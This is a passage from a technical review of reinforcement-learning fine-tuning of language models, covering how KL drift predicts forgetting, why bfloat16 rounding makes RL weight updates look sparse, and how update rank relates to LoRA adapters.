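A model has too many old abilities to test them all, so a measurement that predicts forgetting in general would be useful. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes measuring how far the trained model has drifted from the original model on the new task's prompts.

One study compared GRPO with supervised training on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use as new tasks. The RL reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty. The study trained dozens of models across a range of settings and scored them on six older benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and code. It then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between old and new tasks. With RL, the old scores stayed nearly level as accuracy on the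 new task rose. With supervised training, models that reached the same accuracy lost a large part of their old abilities. A similar comparison on a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model gave the same result.

To find out why, the team built an experiment small enough to run to completion hundreds of times. A three-layer network first learned two tasks, one on pictures of clothes and one on handwritten digits. It then trained on the digits alone, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one. The team measured how much the network forgot about clothes and how well various quantities predicted this, using R², where 1 is a perfect prediction.

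| Change measured between the starting and trained networks | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the starting model from the trained one, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence of the trained model from the starting one, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 norm | 0.34 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |

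The same kind of fit on the language models gave an R² of 0.71. The best predictor is the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model, which is the opposite direction to RLHF's usual KL penalty. To estimate it, a developer generates answers from the reference model once, then scores them under both models at each checkpoint.

The digit task also shows how two models that are always right can drift from the original by different amounts. Suppose that, for an even digit, the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. RL only has to reduce the odd labels' probabilities to zero, which raises each even label to 0.2. The KL divergence of this policy from the original is ln(0.2/0.18), or about 0.11. If the supervised examples label every even digit "0", the network has to put all its probability on that label, and the KL divergence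 is ln(1/0.18), or about 1.71.

RL seems to cause less forgetting than supervised training because the policy learns from its own answers. In a test on the chemistry questions, training only on the policy's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but used examples the policy had not generated, caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. In the digit experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise drift caused even less forgetting than RL.

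If this account is right, LoRA reduces forgetting only when it reaches a given reward with less drift, and the number of trained weights doesn't matter by itself. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found something similar in supervised training after RL, where drift stayed small with LoRA, but also without it when the learning rate and length of training were moderate.

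One of Shenfeld and colleagues' proofs suggests that LoRA could be at a disadvantage. In an idealised setting with a right-or-wrong reward, they show that policy-gradient training ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one, among the policies the model can represent. Freezing weights can only shrink that set, so it can't bring the endpoint closer to the start and may move it farther away. Real networks don't meet the proof's assumptions, and real runs stop early. In Rottman and colleagues' GRPO runs, LoRA instead drifted only about a tenth as far as full training, although both used the same learning rate.

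*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found a looser link between drift and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and tasks (an R² of about 0.27). One model trained with GRPO on a number puzzle had a KL divergence of 70.6, yet improved slightly on other tasks. When trained on instruction following, the same model had a KL divergence of 2.6 but lost 1.6% on other tasks. Developers should therefore use KL divergence only to compare runs on the same task.

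### Why a preference reward may cause more forgetting

The policies in Lin and colleagues' main run learned from their own answers but still forgot a good deal. The reward may explain the difference.

Suppose a checker accepts half of the starting model's answers. The nearest policy that gives only accepted answers doubles the probability of each one, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69, per response. Once the model reaches that policy, every answer earns the same reward, so the reward provides no further training signal.

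A preference model can nearly always rank one answer above another. If a policy learned perfectly to give the best of 32 answers, its KL divergence from the starting model would be ln 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5. A second round starting from that policy would be equivalent to picking the best of 32 × 32 answers from the starting model. After ten rounds, the KL divergence would be almost 34. Actual training moves the policy less than this, but the reward provides no stopping point, so a developer has to limit the change with a KL penalty, early stopping or averaging.

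### LoRA and full weights compared within RL

Very few studies have compared forgetting under LoRA and full-parameter training in RL. In the AlpacaFarm result, LoRA policies kept more factual precision than a released full-parameter model, but the runs also differed in other ways.

Experiments on continual training, where a model learns one task after another, mostly compare RL with supervised training, or one RL algorithm with another. The setting also seems well suited to comparing full-parameter, LoRA and frozen-layer training. *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical. It trains on five tasks in turn and includes LoRA and two of its variants only among the supervised methods. Its four RL baselines are GRPO with a KL penalty, GRPO without one, and two other algorithms.

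Models trained with RL can still forget. *Taming the Implicit* (2026) trained models on sequences of tasks with images and found that RL generally caused much less forgetting than supervised training. GRPO forgot little in most of the early stages but a lot in later ones, and one of the other RL algorithms remained vulnerable to forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), GRPO's forgetting score on object detection rose from 6.7 to 13.1 when the model answered without reasoning first. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found milder forgetting on text tasks, where GRPO ended 1.3% below its starting score on instruction following. In *CapTrack*'s preliminary runs on legal text, GRPO lost about 4% on average, roughly as much as DPO.

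### Which choice matters more

Choosing RL over supervised training probably affects forgetting more than choosing LoRA over full-parameter training. Several teams have found that RL causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues searched over settings for both methods and found less forgetting with RL at equal accuracy on the new task. It is uncertain whether LoRA causes more or less forgetting than full-parameter training. Supervised comparisons have given conflicting results, and the one with the widest search over learning rates found less forgetting with full-parameter training.

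The evidence for this ranking is moderate when a program checks the answers, and it comes mostly from models with a few billion parameters. The evidence is weak for RLHF with a preference model, where researchers first observed the alignment tax and where training on the policy's own answers didn't prevent it. No experiment described here has varied both the training method (RL or supervised) and the weights trained (LoRA or full) at once. That would take four sets of runs from the same starting model, one for each combination, each with its own learning-rate search and all tested on the same benchmarks of the model's earlier abilities.

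A developer who has already decided to use RL needs only the two RL sets. If their frontiers overlap, the developer can choose between LoRA and full training based on memory use, then reduce any remaining forgetting by averaging the chosen policy with the starting model.

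## Counting the weights that RL changes

Full-parameter RL can change every weight of the policy, but most weights usually have exactly the same value in the files saved before and after training. After supervised training, nearly all weights differ. RL may change only a small part of the model, or it may change nearly every weight, most by amounts too small for the file's number format to record.

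### Computing update sparsity

Let θ₀ be the weights just before RL and θ₁ the weights after it, with n weights in each file. Update sparsity is

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights where θ₁ differs from θ₀) / n

If RL changes 2.1 billion of a model's 7 billion weights, the update's sparsity is 70%, the share of weights left unchanged. A short script can compute this by comparing each matrix in the checkpoints from before and after RL, entry by entry, and counting the matches. A sparse update doesn't make the model sparse, because the unchanged weights keep their values rather than becoming zero.

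The earlier of the two files that the script compares should be the supervised model that RL started from, because a comparison with the pretrained model would also count the changes from supervised training. Both files should use the same number format, normally bfloat16. The developer also has to decide how close two values must be to count as equal, and whether to compare the start and end of a run or two neighbouring steps. These two choices account for much of the disagreement between published figures.

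### What the first count found

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training. They use "RL" broadly, to include DPO and three similar preference methods, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. These are most of their main results:

| Trained model | Method | Source of the training signal | Weights unchanged |
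|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | DPO | Preference pairs | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | DPO | Preference pairs | 95.2% |
| Eurus, 7B | KTO | Preference data | 96.0% |
| Mistral, 7B | ORPO | Preference pairs | 76.9% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | PPO | Learned scorer of mathematical steps | 80.8% |
| Eurus-2, 7B | PRIME | Learned scorer of reasoning steps | 77.0% |
| DeepSeekMath, 7B | GRPO | Reward model for mathematics | 68.5% |
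| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Checker | 86.0% |

RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged across the models in the main results. Supervised training left only 6–15% unchanged in the three models checked. None of the RL models was trained with PPO against a model of human preferences, the classic form of RLHF, although the DPO and KTO results suggest that training on preference data leaves a similar share of weights unchanged.

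RL changed a similar share of the weights in every layer and nearly every matrix, and the changes to a typical matrix were close to full rank. The exception was the small normalization layers, which hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues also followed one PRIME run through 21 checkpoints. About 72% of the weights matched their starting values at every checkpoint, 8% changed and later returned, and 20% were different at the end. A weight can move during training without its stored value changing, so saved checkpoints can't confirm the team's description of the 72% as untouched by training.

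### Training only the changed weights

The team's boldest claim is that training only the subnetwork of changed weights would be enough. To test this, they trained all of a model's weights and recorded which ones changed. They then retrained the starting model on the same data with the same settings, but set the gradients of the weights that had not changed to zero.

They did this with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

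| | DPO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that match between the two trained models | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| Test score, all weights trained | 40.3 | 69.8 |
| Test score, only the changed weights trained | 41.9 | 72.2 |

The DPO score averages five reasoning and knowledge tests, and the PRIME score is accuracy on MATH500. The two trained models matched completely when the team allowed differences of up to 0.0001.

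The matches are less surprising than they look, because any weight that didn't change in the first run was frozen in the second and so matches automatically. If the DPO run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, as in the released Tülu model, then only 12.6 points of the 94.0% come from weights that could have differed, or about two thirds of the weights that changed in the first run. The looser tolerance also needs a control, since many of the untrained model's weights would probably match the trained ones to within 0.0001 too.

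The test scores show that these weights were enough, but other sets of weights may be enough too. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) used RL with verifiable rewards to train randomly chosen subsets of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models. It found that these subsets could match full training, though sparser ones needed higher learning rates.

The choice of weights does seem to matter a little. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, chose weights before training, using only the starting model. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics with a checker for 320 steps:

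| Weights trained | Share of the weights | Average of four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 |
| The smallest weights | 59% | 56.7 |
| Small or non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 |
| Non-principal weights only | 50% | 55.4 |
| Principal weights only | 50% | 53.8 |

Principal weights are the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the matrix. Training only those did worst, but it still finished within four points of full training. The random subset did about a point worse than the chosen subset of the same size, a gap small enough that it could change with another random seed.

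### Why two runs change many of the same weights

Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same Tülu model twice with DPO, using different random seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. If the changed weights had been a random selection, 36.7% of those changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual overlap was about 60%. The overlap also exceeded chance when the runs differed in data and algorithm as well as seed. It was 59.1% in one direction, where chance would give 23.0%, and 33.2% in the other, where chance would give 12.9%.

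The team takes this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. But some weights are simply easier to change than others, and that alone would produce overlap. Suppose half the weights are small and have a 66% chance of changing in any run, while the other half are large and have an 8% chance. Each run then changes 37% of the weights. Even if the two runs have nothing else in common, their expected overlap is

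(0.66² + 0.08²) / (0.66 + 0.08) = 0.60

or 60%, the same as Mukherjee's result. These chances are made up, but small weights really do change more often, as Zhu and colleagues found, and the reason lies in how bfloat16 stores numbers.

Zhu and colleagues propose that the overlap comes from the geometry of the pretrained weights instead. To test this, they rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's outputs. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small, and reordering moves them to new positions, so the overlap would have fallen even if only the size of each weight mattered.

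### How bfloat16 hides a small step

A bfloat16 number has 7 fraction bits, so there are 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02, the gap is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012.

RL usually starts from a file saved in bfloat16, so the 32-bit master copy of each weight starts exactly at a value that bfloat16 can represent. The stored bfloat16 weight changes only when the master copy has moved more than halfway to the next such value. For a weight of 0.02, half the gap is about 0.00006, so if each optimizer step is 0.000001, the change takes about 60 steps in the same direction.

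Adam makes this step size easy to estimate. Because it divides its average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient, a steady gradient gives a step equal to the learning rate, however large or small the gradient is. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, show that a step can never exceed

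learning rate × √( (1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂) )

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages forget old gradients. With the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit is ten times the learning rate. Even an artificial sequence, 100,000 tiny gradients followed by large ones, produced a step of only 6.6 times the learning rate.

The table shows how many steps in one direction it takes to change a stored weight, at a typical RL learning rate and at the higher rate of one supervised model that Mukherjee's team examined:

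| Stored weight | Gap between neighbouring values | Steps at 0.000001 | Steps at 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.000004 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 61 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 244 | 12 |
| 1.1 | 0.008 | 3,906 | 195 |

Most weights need many RL steps to change. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, the median weight size ranged from 0.010 to 0.018. The last row may also explain why normalization layers hardly change, since the weights in those layers usually start at 1.

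Some systems keep no 32-bit master weights and add each update directly to the bfloat16 value. Small steps then disappear instead of accumulating. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which examined DPO and supervised training, reports that such systems need a higher learning rate to make up for the lost steps.

### The effect of the tolerance

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the count missed any weight in this range that had only moved to the next value. The smallest weights can move past many values and still count as unchanged, even if they double from 0.000001 to 0.000002.

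An appendix to their paper repeats the count with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which comes close to an exact comparison:

| Trained model | Tolerance 0.00001 | Tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2, PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |

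At the smaller tolerance, almost half of the PPO model's weights count as changed, instead of a fifth. The appendix also includes a second ORPO model that isn't in the main results. Even at the larger tolerance, only 53.2% of its weights count as unchanged, which is below the reported minimum of 68.5%.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting two weights as equal if they differed by less than 0.1% of the larger. Two different bfloat16 values always differ by more than that, so the test gives the same result as comparing the stored bits. In a newer set of models, all trained by RL with checkable rewards, 36–92% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised training.

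The recount lowers the figures for RL but leaves a wide gap between RL and supervised training. In one fairly well-matched pair, both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base, trained on mathematics and reached similar accuracy. Supervised training left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3% unchanged.

### What happens in 32 bits

If rounding hides most of the changes, they should appear in the 32-bit master weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the master weights and the bfloat16 weights before and after each update of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The five setups included GRPO, two of its variants, and RL for agents. In every setup, more than 99.4% of the master weights changed at each update, but only 0.6–0.7% of the bfloat16 weights did.

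They also rounded the master weights from the GRPO run to other formats:

| Number format | Weights changed by one update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16, with 10 bits for the digits | 2.43% |
| bfloat16, with 7 bits for the digits | 0.61% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 0.07% |

The training run, data and updates were the same in every row, and only the rounding differed. The number format must therefore be the reason almost no weights changed from one step to the next.

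Miahi and Belilovsky reached the same conclusion with five smaller models from three families, using GRPO with a mathematics checker and a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the gradients were non-zero at each step, but about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. This suggests that most weights do receive a training signal.

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate during RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that sparsity mostly vanishes when training and weight storage are entirely in 32 bits, and that the model performs no better.

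The optimizer also affects the count. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compared several optimizers in RL and found that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changed far fewer stored weights than AdamW, a common version of Adam. SGD doesn't enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients, so rounding erases more of those steps. Policies trained with SGD performed about as well, which suggests that the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a policy has learned.

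### One step and a whole run

The 99% figure is for a single step and the 36–92% range is for a whole run, so they don't conflict. Master weights keep moving from step to step, and more of them leave their starting intervals as training continues.

The share of weights that changes in a single step can't be extrapolated to a whole run, because the same weights tend to change repeatedly. If each step instead changed a new random 0.6% of the weights, only 0.994⁴⁰⁰, or 9%, would still have their original values after 400 steps. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update, about three quarters of the weights that changed had already changed in an earlier one. Small weights have narrow intervals, which their master copies cross often, while a large weight's master copy may never leave its interval.

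Longer runs generally leave fewer weights unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging models trained with verifiable rewards, reports that the share of weights unchanged since the start of training falls as training goes on. In the recount by Zhu and colleagues, three models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics or code had 46–54% of their weights unchanged, compared with 38% for one trained from the same model for over 3,000 steps on mixed tasks.

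Mukherjee and colleagues saw update sparsity in their PRIME run level off at about 80%, and they note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero left 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Training length clearly isn't the only influence on sparsity. A very large model trained with a low learning rate can have sparser updates than a small model trained with a high one, even after many more steps.

### Weighing the data against the rounding

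Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on data close to what the policy would write itself. They argue that the policy's weights shouldn't need to change much if it already gives a response a high probability. The other causes they tested had little effect. For example, a GRPO run with a KL penalty left 69.8% of the weights unchanged, and one without it left 68.8%.

Their evidence for the role of data comes from varying the data and the training method separately:

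| Training | Data close to the policy's own outputs? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the policy's own selected answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| Supervised, over repeated rounds of such answers | Yes | 69.4% |
| Ordinary supervised training | No | 6.8% |
| DPO after supervised training on similar data | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO without that earlier training, Llama | No | 6.8% |
| DPO without that earlier training, Zephyr | No | 7.7% |

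The DPO rows best support this explanation, because the same training method gives very different results with different data. But the comparison lists no learning rates, and several of the models come from different projects. The 7.7% entry for Zephyr may also be a mistake, since the paper's text gives 6.8%.

Learning rates differ greatly among the models in the main comparison. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) collected them from the original projects. One of the supervised models used a peak rate of 0.00002. The PPO and GRPO models trained on mathematics used 0.000001, and PRIME used 0.0000005, one-fortieth of the supervised rate.

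A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every weight takes 1,200 steps, each the size of the learning rate and equally likely to go up or down. The steps mostly cancel, leaving a typical movement of √1,200, or about 35 steps. The table gives the chance that a stored weight ends up unchanged:

| Stored weight | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0.02 | 92% | 7% |
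| Near 0.01 | 62% | 4% |

These figures are close to the published ones for RL and supervised training, even though the calculation includes no data. Real steps aren't random, so the match doesn't prove that learning rates explain the whole difference, but it shows that they could. The original comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of data.

The data may still affect how consistently a weight's steps point in one direction. If every weight moved by the full learning rate of 0.000001 in the same direction at all 400 steps of a run, each would travel 0.0004, enough to change any stored weight smaller than 0.125. Nearly all the weights would then differ by the end of the run. Since most don't, their steps must largely cancel out or be smaller than the learning rate. Supervised training on unfamiliar text might push weights more consistently than RL does, and so leave fewer of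 them unchanged even at the same learning rate.

Zhu and colleagues argue that precision amplifies the sparsity but can't cause it alone, because their software keeps the optimizer's values in 32 bits. They say RL must also consistently favour certain weights. This argument doesn't rule out rounding as the main cause. 32-bit master weights keep small steps from being lost, but a master weight can accumulate every step and still round to its original value when the run ends.

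They also found that RL changes principal weights less often than chance would predict. Rounding would produce some of this effect too, because principal weights tend to be large. When they excluded the small principal weights, the overlap between the remaining ones and the weights RL changed fell further, as expected if size causes the effect.

Rounding combined with low learning rates is therefore the better-supported explanation for the unchanged weights. Training on the policy's own outputs plausibly has an effect too, but the evidence does not yet separate it from the effect of the learning rate.

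### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most useful control would be supervised training at an RL learning rate. A developer would train two copies of the same model for the same number of optimizer steps, using Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.000001. One copy would train on the model's own correct answers and the other on answers written by people or another model. If about 70% of the weights stay unchanged in both copies, the learning rate explains the usual contrast between RL and supervised training. If nearly all the weights still change in the copy trained on outside answers, the data matters a great deal.

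Repeating the comparison at several learning rates would show whether the difference persists, though RL may be unstable at the highest rates. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, rates above about 0.000005 made GRPO unstable.

Other controls would test the claims about a special subnetwork:

| Claim | Control | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Most weights play no part in RL | Save the 32-bit master weights and measure how far each one moved | Most movements are close to zero, not just below the rounding limit |
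| Different runs choose the same weights | Compare the overlap with chance among weights of similar size | The overlap stays well above chance |
| The changed weights are special | Train random sets with the same number and sizes of weights, with a tuned learning rate | The random sets reach lower reward |

Saving the master weights at the start and end of training is the easiest of these to add to an existing run. Each copy takes 4 bytes per weight, or 28 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. The developer can then plot the size of every change instead of counting the weights that didn't change. This would also show whether LoRA and full training move the model by similar amounts. A count can't show that, because even a low-rank adapter can change nearly every weight.

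### What remains if rounding explains the zeros

The counts still show that RL at normal learning rates changes most weights only slightly. If a stored weight is the same after training, its master copy has moved by no more than half the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values, which is at most 0.4% of the weight's size. The bfloat16 model computes with the rounded values, so changes that rounding removes don't affect its output. But the counts don't show that the unchanged weights received no updates during training, and small weight changes don't by themselves make alignment shallow.

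The sparsity can also reduce the amount of data the trainer sends when it updates the machines that generate responses. If fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 values have changed since the last transfer, the trainer can send only those values and their positions. The receiving machine replaces the old values and then has exactly the same model as the trainer. Sending the new values instead of the differences avoids rounding errors from repeated addition.

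If only 1% of the weights change (99% sparsity), sending just those weights makes the transfer 33 times smaller. The reduction is less than a hundredfold because each changed weight needs 2 bytes for its value and 4 for its position, while a full transfer uses 2 bytes per weight. Storing the distance from one changed weight to the next, and then compressing the result, reduces the size further. Hu and colleagues report reductions of 32–54 times before compression and 60–101 times after it, on models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Over 500 steps on the 30-billion-parameter model, the reward curve was nearly indistinguishable from that of a run with full transfers.

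Miahi and Belilovsky used the same approach to train 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics and coding tasks over the public internet. The average transfer was 108 MB instead of 14 GB, about 130 times smaller. They estimate that if the trainer works for 50 seconds between transfers, a connection of 0.2 gigabits per second is enough to keep it busy 90% of the time, while full transfers would need 20 gigabits per second. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes another system that sends only the changed bfloat16 values between distant machines.

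Sending only the weights that changed removes much of LoRA's advantage in update size. A rank-16 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 96 MB in 16 bits, close to the 108 MB average for full training of slightly smaller models. A rank-1 adapter is still far smaller.

Sending updates between several trainers is harder because almost all the values in their gradients are non-zero. Miahi and Belilovsky let each trainer take four or eight steps on its own between exchanges. Each trainer then sends only the total changes large enough to alter a bfloat16 value and adds the rest to its next update. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each trainer's transfer from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. Learning was sometimes slower at first, but the final models performed about as well as those trained with full transfers.

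Although most of the stored weights stay the same, the trainer doesn't use less memory. Nearly every master weight changes at every step, so full training still needs gradients and optimizer state for all of them. A developer who chose LoRA because full training wouldn't fit in memory therefore still can't switch to full training.

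## How a rank-one adapter can match an update that measures as full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues found that full-parameter RL produced weight changes that were close to full rank. Averaged over a model's matrices, the rank was 99.8% of the maximum for a Tülu model trained with DPO, 99.2% for a Llama-3 model trained with KTO, 99.5% for a Eurus model trained with PRIME and 99.4% for DeepSeekMath, trained with GRPO. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 99.4% means about 4,070 independent directions. Thinking Machines Lab nevertheless matched full training on mathematics with rank-one adapters, which change each matrix they adapt in only one independent direction.

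Both results can be true because an update's rank is a poor indicator of what it does, and very different updates can reach the same reward.

### Rank and size are different measurements

Just as TinyLoRA splits W into rank-one pieces, we can split an update by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a vector of length one, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. For an input x, the first term adds u₁ to the layer's output, scaled by σ₁ and by how far x points along v₁.

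The rank is the number of singular values above zero, however small they are. Software ignores values below a cut-off, usually tiny, to allow for rounding errors. For a 4,096-wide 32-bit matrix, PyTorch's default cut-off is 1/2,048 of the largest singular value.

To see how much of an update lies in its largest direction, we need σ₁² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. That sum equals the sum of the update's squared entries, so the ratio is a share of the update's squared size. Here are three made-up updates to a 4,096-wide matrix:

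| Singular values | Rank | Share held by the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 100, then all zeros | 1 | 100% |
| 100, then 4,095 ones | 4,096 | 71% |
| 10, then 4,095 ones | 4,096 | 2.4% |

The last two have the same rank, but only the first of them is close to a change in a single direction.

Full training would tend to produce a high-rank update even with exact arithmetic. The gradient from one token is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of the error vector at the layer's output and the layer's input. A batch sums these matrices over many thousands of tokens, and Adam then rescales each entry separately. The stored changes can also be sparse and still have high rank. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can have full rank with only 4,096 nonzero entries, which is 0.02% of the total.

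### How rounding can turn rank one into rank four

The models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared were all stored in bfloat16, and rounding can itself raise the rank. The following 4 × 4 example is an illustration with invented weights. The weights on the diagonal are near 0.001, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0000076 apart. All the others are near 0.02, where the gap is 16 times as wide. Call the smaller gap c, and suppose that training adds c to every weight:

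| Row | Weights before | Change in 32 bits | Change in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | c, c, c, c | c, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.02, 0.001, 0.02, 0.02 | c, c, c, c | 0, c, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.001, 0.02 | c, c, c, c | 0, 0, c, 0 |
| 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.001 | c, c, c, c | 0, 0, 0, c |

The 32-bit change has rank one because all its rows are the same. Rounding erases it wherever the weight is large, so only four entries remain, one in each row and column. No row of the stored change is a combination of the others, so its rank is four. Its four singular values are all c, whereas those of the 32-bit change are 4c and three zeros.

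If training continues until every weight has moved by 10c, the large weights also round to their next value, a jump of 16c. The stored change then has 10c on the diagonal and 16c elsewhere. Its singular values are 58c, 6c, 6c and 6c, so the largest now accounts for 97% of the squared size, up from 25%. The rank is still four, even though the stored change is now close to a rank-one matrix.

This example shows that rounding can raise the measured rank, but not how much of the rank in real models comes from rounding. A developer who merged a rank-1 adapter into bfloat16 weights and compared the result with the original weights might also measure a rank far above one for the same reason.

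### Where RL moves the weights

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues look at the singular directions of the original weight matrix W rather than those of the update. They claim that RL with verifiable rewards learns mostly outside W's principal directions, the ones with the largest singular values, while supervised training changes them. Where an update points is separate from its rank, since a rank-one update can point along W's largest singular direction or its thousandth.

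Their main evidence compares W with the trained matrix W′ in two ways. The first is the angle between the spaces spanned by the k largest singular directions before and after training. The second is the change in the singular values themselves:

drift in the spectrum = ‖σ(W′) − σ(W)‖ / ‖σ(W)‖

where σ(W) is the list of W's singular values. The team applied both measures to a Qwen3-8B model that had gone through supervised training and then RL, to a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 RL steps, and to two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, one trained by each method to similar accuracy on mathematics. RL turned the top directions only slightly and left the singular values almost identical, while supervised training changed both much more. Six models trained as agents showed the same pattern as the RL models. So did two Llama-3 models trained on preference data with DPO and SimPO, which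 is as close as this evidence comes to RLHF with a reward model.

The difference in size between the updates might explain this contrast without any difference in direction. Zhu and colleagues themselves cite two standard bounds:

|σₖ(W′) − σₖ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ(W) − σₖ₊₁(W))

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the update's largest singular value and θ is the largest angle by which the top k directions turn. If ‖ΔW‖ is 0.001 and the gap in the second formula is 0.1, the top directions can't turn by more than about 0.6 degrees, whatever the update's direction. RL updates are small. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised updates were 10 to 100 times as large. A useful control would shrink the supervised update to the size of the RL update, then measure the angles again. Matching the two models on accuracy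 doesn't equalize the sizes of their updates.

### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with three steps, which they call gates. The first is that each RL step changes the policy's outputs only a little, because the policy trains on its own responses. They show that if one step produces a KL divergence of at most K, the size of the weight change is at most about

√(2K / μ)

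where μ is the lowest curvature among the directions that the step uses. Curvature here means how quickly the KL divergence grows as the weights move. The proof assumes that the policy's probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, that K is small, and that μ is above zero.

The second gate is the pretrained model's geometry, which they say steers this limited change away from the principal directions and into directions of low curvature. The third is bfloat16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

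The first bound can be very loose. With K at 0.0001, it limits the weight change to 0.14 if μ is 0.01, but to 14 if μ is 0.000001. It also covers only a single step, and the policy's drift rose steadily over the team's run without a KL penalty. Supervised training also takes small steps at a low enough learning rate, so a limit on each step alone can't distinguish the two methods.

The argument for the second gate has the larger gap. The theorems show that a small update can't disturb W's top directions much, but the theory relies on experiments to show that the RL gradient points away from those directions. Measuring curvature took too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning, so the team used principal weights as a stand-in. Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding also protects large weights from change.

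A measurement by Yin and colleagues fits the theory less well. They trained all the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a mathematics checker and found that the update was spread evenly across W's singular directions. In a matrix with 1,536 directions, the top 32 would then hold only about 2% of the update. Most of the update is therefore outside the principal directions, as Zhu and colleagues say, but the same would be true of an update in a random direction. If the update avoided the principal directions, their share would be clearly below 2%.

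### Adapters that start from the principal directions

PiSSA, the LoRA variant that starts from the principal directions of W, allows a more direct test. If RL has to update W outside those directions, PiSSA should do badly. Zhu and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with PiSSA and with ordinary LoRA for 200 steps, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tried ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001. They repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at rank 64.

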